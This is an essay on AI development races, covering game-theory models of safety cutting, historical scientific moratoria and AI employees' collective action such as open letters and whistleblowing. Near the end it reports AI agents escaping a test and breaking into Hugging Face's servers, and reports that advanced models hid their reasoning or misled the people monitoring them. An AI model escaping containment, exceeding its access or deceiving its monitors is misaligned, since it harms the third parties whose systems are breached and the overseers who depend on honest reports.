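Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive. These pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can rarely judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests ways to encourage cooperation, such as shared safety tests and a "Windfall Clause" under which companies would share extraordinary profits more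 broadly.

The analysis assumes that being first is very valuable, but Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the advantage of going first.

### How a race wears down safety

The payoff tables treat caution as a yes-or-no choice, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a matter of degree. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners.

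A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. This could happen in practice, since a laboratory may know its budget but not how hard the problem is. Both teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by 0.01.

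1. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points.
2. Winning instead of letting the rival win is worth s × e, which here is just s. The expected gain is therefore about 0.0067 × s.
3. The team had a one-in-two chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster. The expected cost is 0.005.
4. The team keeps cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They are equal at s = 0.75.

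So the teams settle on a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 per cent risk of disaster. The general formula is s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.3. Each team then has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as before.

Now let each team learn its own capability. In the two-team example its best choice becomes s = c/2, because a weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by e. With capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these risks for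 µ = 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But at the lower level of enmity, publishing all capabilities is slightly safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win without skimping on safety.

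These results rest on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can make an agreement or punish a rival. At e = 1, a team also regards a rival's safe success as no better than a catastrophe, so safety matters to it only if it wins. Few real developers can be that hostile, so the percentages are best used to compare scenarios. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

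### Knowing that a rival has stopped

Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about each other's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

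Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster. The firm will keep developing whatever its rival does. Once the monthly risk rises to 4 per cent, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone does not remove the danger. A single race can therefore start like the prisoner's dilemma and turn into an assurance game as the technology becomes more dangerous.

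If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both will have stopped by the time further development is no longer worth the risk. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, since a firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium of the model (an outcome in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan) ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or continue until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

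Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust. Each firm then loses less by waiting, so it may hold out for proof that the other has stopped. The firms in this model count only their own profits, so they may stop long after the public would have wanted them to.

The two models give anyone designing a mechanism reason to be careful about what it reveals. Publishing how close the leading developers are to one another could make them more reckless, while proof that a rival has halted a training run could persuade the others to halt too. Unfortunately, an inspector who can confirm that a run has halted will often also learn how close the developers are.

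### Mistakes made in good faith

People can take a dangerous step without being greedy or competing with anyone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin thought the rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting, but they became the country's most reviled pest. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use his story to illustrate how the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the results when any one member of a group can act for all.

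Suppose ten developers are considering a dangerous step, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. So there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 64 per cent.

The risk depends on how independent the developers' judgments are. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that anyone went ahead would be closer to 5 per cent. Greater diversity of opinion therefore makes a mistaken launch more likely here, although it is normally a good thing.

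Penalties for cheating and proof of good intentions don't address this problem, because the developer who goes ahead believes it is helping. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or deferring to the group. Majority voting would be very effective in the example, because the chance that six or more of the ten developers independently make the same mistake is about three in a million. Requiring everyone's consent would be too cautious. If each developer also had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, vetoes would block 40 per cent of safe steps.

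Deferring to the group has a drawback, too. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They concede that history may not favor their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. They suggest that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so a bias toward acting alone did some good. They think this bias is less needed in modern science, which rewards whoever gets there first. The case for deference is also stronger when a step cannot be undone, as Austin's could not.

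### When regulation only slows useful work

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when society would gain from restraining a race. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. A developer that skips safety work moves s times as fast but has a probability r of losing everything it has won. The model gives two thresholds for a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way.

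If two developers are both careful, they share the prize. If both are reckless, they share it s times sooner but lose it with probability r. Caution is better for the group when r is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a reckless developer that faces a careful one wins the whole prize, so caution spreads by imitation only when r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for the group when r is above 33 per cent, but it spreads only when r is above 78 per cent.

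When the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, developers are careful without a law, so passing one would change little. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they cut corners although all would be better off if none did, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, the gains from speed exceed the expected losses, and a rule requiring caution only delays something useful. Having more developers widens the range in which regulation helps, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless member who wins. Han and colleagues find that developers may be too careful in a long race, where the prize is distant, and that less monitoring can then raise welfare.

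This does not justify accepting a 33 per cent risk of catastrophe, because the model measures welfare only as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, a disaster means that the reckless developer loses its own winnings. Han and colleagues also let other participants in the race share the loss, but they do not count harm to anyone outside it. If a failure could kill bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower level of risk.

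Regulators also can't tell which range they are in without knowing the risk and the gain in speed, which they usually don't know early in a technology's life. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this. Before a race, developers can choose to commit to safety, and the commitment binds only if both sides make it. Anyone who then breaks it receives a penalty that slows them down. Developers who refuse to commit are free to take risks, but an opponent who would have been careful under an agreement then takes risks too.

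In the simulations, this worked better than punishment alone where caution was needed, and it left harmless risk-taking unpunished. It still depends on somebody being able to detect a breach and slow the offender, which an ordinary company pledge does not provide. Regulators also need incentives. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) builds on an earlier model in which regulation was effective and development was safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

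### Is it really an arms race?

Grace objects that people often assume AI development is an arms race without checking the payoffs. Anyone who thinks building a system means near-certain death has no reason to build it first. If the danger is large but not near-certain, holding back together may still be stable. She adds that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, since countries have barely pursued human cloning, apparently without any explicit agreement.

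She also describes a case in which racing is a mistake, though it looks sensible. Your opponent is putting everything into capability and nothing into safety, and would be a slightly worse winner than you. An unsafe system has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. Putting everything into safety would leave you no chance of winning, but half the benefit of your safety work would reach your opponent. In her model you should still do that, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win unsafely yourself. Grace acknowledges that her models are flawed and that the answer changes with the numbers.

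Grace's opponents reply that if a rival will build anyway, and would do worse things if it won, even a small chance of winning safely is worth pursuing. They also doubt that the rival would use safety research shared with it. Both replies depend on facts about the rival, and this favors Grace because people who use the race to justify building seldom establish those facts.

A more serious difficulty is that developers may disagree about the danger. A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent is in the prisoner's dilemma and will build. A rival who puts it at 60 per cent would hold back if the first did too, but because the first is going to build, the rival does better by building as well (−7 rather than −10). A single optimistic developer can therefore draw a more pessimistic one into a race.

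How bad developers think a catastrophe would be matters as much as how likely they think it is. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, far below the 45 per cent at which her prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing the race. If it were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. Two developers with the same forecast could then be playing different games because one cares more about what happens to everyone else.

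The statements from the World Economic Forum fit either table, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a race. It would be more informative to ask Hassabis and Amodei whether they would keep pausing if every competitor had stopped and nobody could check on them. Few executives would say no in public, so researchers need to look at what developers do. When one developer visibly slows down, its rivals should tend to slow down too if they are in an assurance game, and to use the chance to get ahead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers would need several such episodes to tell which game it is, because a rival might also slow down for lack of chips or money.

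Internal documents would also help, because the risk estimates and revenue forecasts that a board sees before a launch are closer to the real payoffs than anything the company tells the public. Market data could show how much the winner gains, for example whether customers stay with the first company to offer a new capability or switch once others have copied it. In a model of rival countries, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

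Laboratory games can't show which payoff table applies to real companies, because the experimenters choose the payoffs, but they can show how people behave once the payoffs are fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants play a repeated race in which risky moves brought faster progress but a growing chance of private loss. Falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, the developer most likely to break an agreement is the one that thinks it is losing, and inspectors should watch it at least as closely as the leader.

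Until there is better evidence, a designer who cannot tell which game the developers are playing should favor penalties wherever a mistake would be irreversible, because a large enough penalty works in both games. For smaller, reversible risks, it makes sense to try commitments and shared information first, because penalties could also prevent the useful work that Han and colleagues worry about losing.

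## When scientists agreed to hold back: five cases from physics and biology

Researchers have several times asked their colleagues to hold back from work those colleagues could do and wanted to do. Everyone asked had to guess what the others would do, much like the developers in Grace's payoff tables. Five such attempts, one by physicists and four by biologists, ended very differently.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

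Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. Two years later he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and doubted that his chain reaction would work.

The question became urgent in January 1939, when news of uranium fission reached New York. If each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). By mid-March both men had evidence that fission releases neutrons. Fermi still wanted to publish but agreed to delay because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

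Szilard's group then came close to an international agreement. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington agreed to it, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then cabled that he would publish.

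Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. He also needed to be first to raise money for research on nuclear power. And he could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. In an assurance game, this kind of distrust makes cooperation fail. The Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too. In late April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Germany wrote to their government about it.

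A second attempt to withhold results succeeded a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

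Around June the physicist Gregory Breit used his position at the National Research Council to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, describes the scheme as purely voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit. The scheme restricted only publication, and Szilard and his friends were urging the government at the same time to pay for more fission research.

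### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Recombinant DNA techniques put genetic material from one organism into another. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer some of these experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the experiments were those with animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the method and stood to lose by waiting. Their signatures were evidence of good faith that Szilard, who had no job in 1939, could not offer.

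Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The moratorium had relied on peer pressure, but in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the work it funded and enforced them through its grants.

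Critics say that Asilomar kept the public out and reduced a large question to laboratory safety. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the meeting was held to review the science and deal with "potential biohazards". That purpose left out who would benefit from the technology, who would own it and whether people should alter living things in this way. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the participants an elite group. The historian Luis Campos points out that they hardly discussed the people the technology would affect, and began drafting guidelines only after the lawyers had mentioned liability (reported in Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026).

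Defenders reply that the participants had a few days to decide whether and how to resume the experiments, and that they could answer a question about containment but not one about the future of life. A broader agenda might have produced no agreement. The public could also take part later, as it did in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council held hearings on recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and suspended some of it, and a panel of residents then recommended letting it go ahead with extra safeguards. These arguments are a good defense of a short emergency pause. The Cambridge case also suggests that the critics were right about the public, since ordinary residents handled the technical questions quite well.

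### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 the laboratories of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread readily between ferrets. A US advisory board feared that terrorists might use the results and asked two journals to leave out key details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier admitted that they were worried about the government stopping the work. NIH had paid for both studies and promised to observe the pause.

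The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that experts had reviewed the safety of the work carefully enough. The signers ended the pause in January 2013, before the US government had finished its own rules. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that did not depend on NIH money, while Kawaoka had to wait because of how his work was funded.

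The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision premature because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an assessment. The researchers had chosen the aims of the pause and then judged for themselves that those aims had been met. Meanwhile, both journals had published the disputed papers in full, so anyone could read how to do the experiments the signers had agreed not to do.

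Government funders later took over. The Obama administration paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, and a new framework followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025). In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But stopping privately funded work would require a new law, according to a footnote in the policy.

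### Edited babies, 2015 to 2018

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing genes, made it plausible to alter an embryo in ways that its descendants would inherit. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore publicly discouraged attempting this in patients. That December the organizers of a summit convened by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies called it irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, provided nobody implanted them.

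Every fertility clinic and every competent biologist in the world had to comply, and the restraint lasted less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he was doing, but none stopped him.

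His university fired him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. These penalties may deter others, but they came after the births. He seems to have believed that he was helping families affected by HIV, which makes him a good example of the optimist in Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist's curse.

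### Mirror life, since 2024

Many biological molecules can have a left-handed or right-handed form, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and current estimates put it 10 to 30 years away. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They opposed creating such organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and urged funders not to support attempts, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

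Some of the people involved had been working toward mirror life themselves. In 2019, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala shared a $4 million grant for it from the US National Science Foundation. She later gave up the goal, and Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, written by people involved in the warning, reports that no scientist is known to still have it. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have refused to pay for such work. The US policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as prohibited research.

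Researchers lose little by waiting to build mirror cells. They once hoped the cells would mass-produce mirror molecules for medicine, but advances in chemical synthesis have made the cells unnecessary for this, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). The remaining motive is largely the challenge of building one.

The agreement weakens as the forbidden area grows. Adamala would stop before making a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, replies that mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs and are still very far from life. The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington doubts the danger, arguing in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror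 bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones.

A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland (2026) found in *Danger in the mirror* that no major scientific body had imposed one. Ireland also describes plans to use the delay better than the flu researchers did. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants to fund experiments on whether immune systems would recognize mirror bacteria. These experiments would not require building the organism.

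### What separated the attempts that held

The table lists the two fission attempts separately because one failed and the other succeeded. The entries are rough judgments, and "cheap to wait" refers to most of the researchers involved.

| Attempt | Few laboratories | Breaches visible | Funders in control | Cheap to wait | Agreement about danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Collapsed within weeks |
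| Fission, 1940 | Fairly | Yes | No, but journals were | Partly | Yes | Held through the war |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Held until rules replaced it |
| Bird flu | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Held for a year |
| Edited babies | No | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Broken within three years |
| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Holding, but untested |

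An agreement to hold back can fail even when few laboratories are involved. In early 1939 only Paris and Columbia were doing the key experiment, and the agreement still collapsed. A small group is easier to persuade, but any one member can wreck the agreement.

The two fission attempts make the best comparison, because they involved the same science and many of the same people. By June 1940 the German army was defeating France, so the danger was easier to believe in. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. But by then Breit also had an official position and could work through a few editors, and the French, now at war, had stopped publishing. Nobody can tell from this comparison which change mattered most.

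Agreement about the danger helped in 1940 and 1974, but it did not stop He Jiankui. The flu researchers never agreed that their work was too dangerous, but much of it stayed on hold because NIH funded it. The attempts that held usually gave a supporter of the pause control over something a defector needed, such as a grant or a place in a journal. He Jiankui needed neither, since he had his own money and willing patients. In 1974 the control was looser, and researchers held back mainly because of opinion among a small group of colleagues.

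It also helped when scientists lost little by waiting, and organizers could sometimes reduce that loss. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard suggested paying young physicists who held back, since they had not yet established their reputations.

All of this is weak evidence. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only six rows, so many other explanations would fit equally well. These cases are also famous, while appeals that colleagues ignored tend to be forgotten. The cases are not independent either, since Berg and Baltimore helped lead two of them and the flu researchers partly copied the pause of the 1970s. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, which could bias the entries. Mirror life has not yet tested anyone's restraint, because nobody can build it.

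Even if researchers keep to a pause, it may be a mistake. Some critics think Asilomar was too alarmist and frightened the public for no good reason, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The cases are much better evidence about whether researchers can stop than about whether they should have.

### How AI development compares

AI development clearly meets one of the five conditions. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, so an agreement to hold back on those models would need few parties. The work is only partly visible to outsiders, who notice when a company releases a model but may not notice a training run or a model used only internally. Breit's method would catch little of this hidden work, because companies that keep their results secret for commercial reasons don't send them to journals.

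Funding is the largest difference between these cases and AI. NIH could hold up Kawaoka's work because it had no stake in his finishing first. An AI company's investors usually do have a stake in the company finishing first, and they may want to speed the work up. Under the American policy on pathogens, institutions that take federal money must report dangerous research even when someone else pays for it, but institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominated a field it would be too late.

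Commercial returns also make waiting expensive. A biologist who paused in 1974 lost about seven months of certain experiments and could do others in the meantime. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival while still paying for its data centers. Joliot faced a milder version of this problem, which was one reason he refused.

Software is also much easier to copy than a virus or a cell. To repeat Fouchier's experiment, a laboratory needs secure facilities, ferrets and skilled staff. Somebody who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, needs only enough computers to run it. Once a company or a thief publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. If the companies that train new models paused, the released ones would therefore stay in circulation, and others could go on modifying them. The nearest comparison is the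 carbon measurement of 1940, which would have been as useful to a German physicist who read it in a journal as it was to Fermi.

Researchers also disagree about the danger. AI researchers have signed public warnings, but the typical respondent in the survey that Grace cites thought human extinction unlikely, and many developers expect great benefits. It is also hard to say exactly what people should refrain from. Berg's group could name types of experiment, but a training run that makes a model better at medicine may also make it better at dangerous things. Drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable training runs would be at least as hard as drawing one around mirror ribosomes.

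Supporters of a pause in AI would therefore need to control some other scarce input. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity. A government could restrict either, though the firms that sell them profit from selling more. Training also takes skilled researchers, who can refuse to do the work.

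## What AI researchers and employees can do together

Refusing to work is the strongest measure researchers can take, but they have seldom done it. They have far more often endorsed principles, withheld publications or signed public letters, and a few have told outsiders what their employers were doing.

### Principles and limits on publication

Shared principles work mainly through reputation. Once researchers have publicly endorsed a rule, colleagues can hold them to it, and newcomers learn what the profession expects. In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and produced 23 principles. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2017) reports that more than 1,200 AI researchers and 2,300 other people had signed them by July. The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting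 corners on safety.

This rule is so vague that it is hard to break, because nobody defined the safety standards or a way to check compliance. Elon Musk signed the principles and in 2023 founded xAI, which joined the race. Aguirre and colleagues, whose institute had organized the meeting, conceded within months of it that "aspirational principles alone are not enough".

Researchers who limit publication try to keep dangerous results from people who would misuse them, or at least to delay those people while others prepare. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy in August,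 which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing, so OpenAI gained six months at most. Its defenders could answer that it was practicing for more dangerous models.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to make authors think about harm before they published. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society. Reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement alone, but ethics reviewers examined papers that raised serious concerns. The next year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

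A conference, like Breit's committee, cannot control work that nobody submits to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both safety and competition. This sort of secrecy mostly prevents outsiders from seeing what a company is doing. It has few drawbacks for the company and does not slow its research.

### Public letters

A letter can show governments that experts are worried, and show experts what their colleagues think. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Asilomar meeting, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who had registered xAI that month, but no leading developer paused.

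In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. No government adopted the ban, although Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a permanent one, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

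AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 by July 29. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division (Pacing the Frontier, 2026).

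OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably. OpenAI said that progress might at some point become so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, pointed to a need for such tools. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes both statements.

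The letter attracted these signers partly because its request was more modest than those in earlier letters. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises its writers for requesting preparations for a slowdown rather than a slowdown itself, and for avoiding the words "pause" and "shutdown". This allowed people who thought the danger was years away to sign, but it also allowed an executive to sign while intending to keep training at full speed.

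### Telling outsiders

Employees know about dangers that regulators can't see. If the law protects employees who report them, regulators learn more, and executives have to assume that a reckless decision may be exposed. Ordinary whistleblower law protects only people who report violations of the law, but a company can create a grave risk without breaking any law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the best-known case. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding a "right to warn".

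The law has since moved a little in their direction. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger of catastrophe to the authorities, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. In August 2026 the EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act, so an employee again needs a breach to report.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect all employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*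 (2026).

Protection is hard to enforce when an employer can give another reason for a dismissal. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluation group. OpenAI had itself brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press reported all of this in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

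In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it fired the researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns had played any part. It also mentioned a further breach of trust without describing it. The three denied leaking to the press and wrote that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But colleagues who don't know exactly why the three were fired have reason to avoid anything that resembles what they did, including contact with outside evaluators.

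Others have resigned and then spoken out. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week in February. Jacob Coxon's departure in September drew more attention, partly because his job had been to make models more capable. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of interviews in *New York Magazine*, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic in May and resigned afraid of the models Anthropic would train next. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns.

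Employees can also talk to reporters anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it.

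OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." We can't tell from two dozen sources how common either view is among thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are still good evidence of a serious dispute, particularly since neither company denied it.

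Disclosure can go wrong in the way Bostrom and colleagues described, because a single mistaken employee among thousands can publish something harmful. This is a good reason to direct disclosures to a regulator, which can check a claim before acting on it.

### Refusing to work

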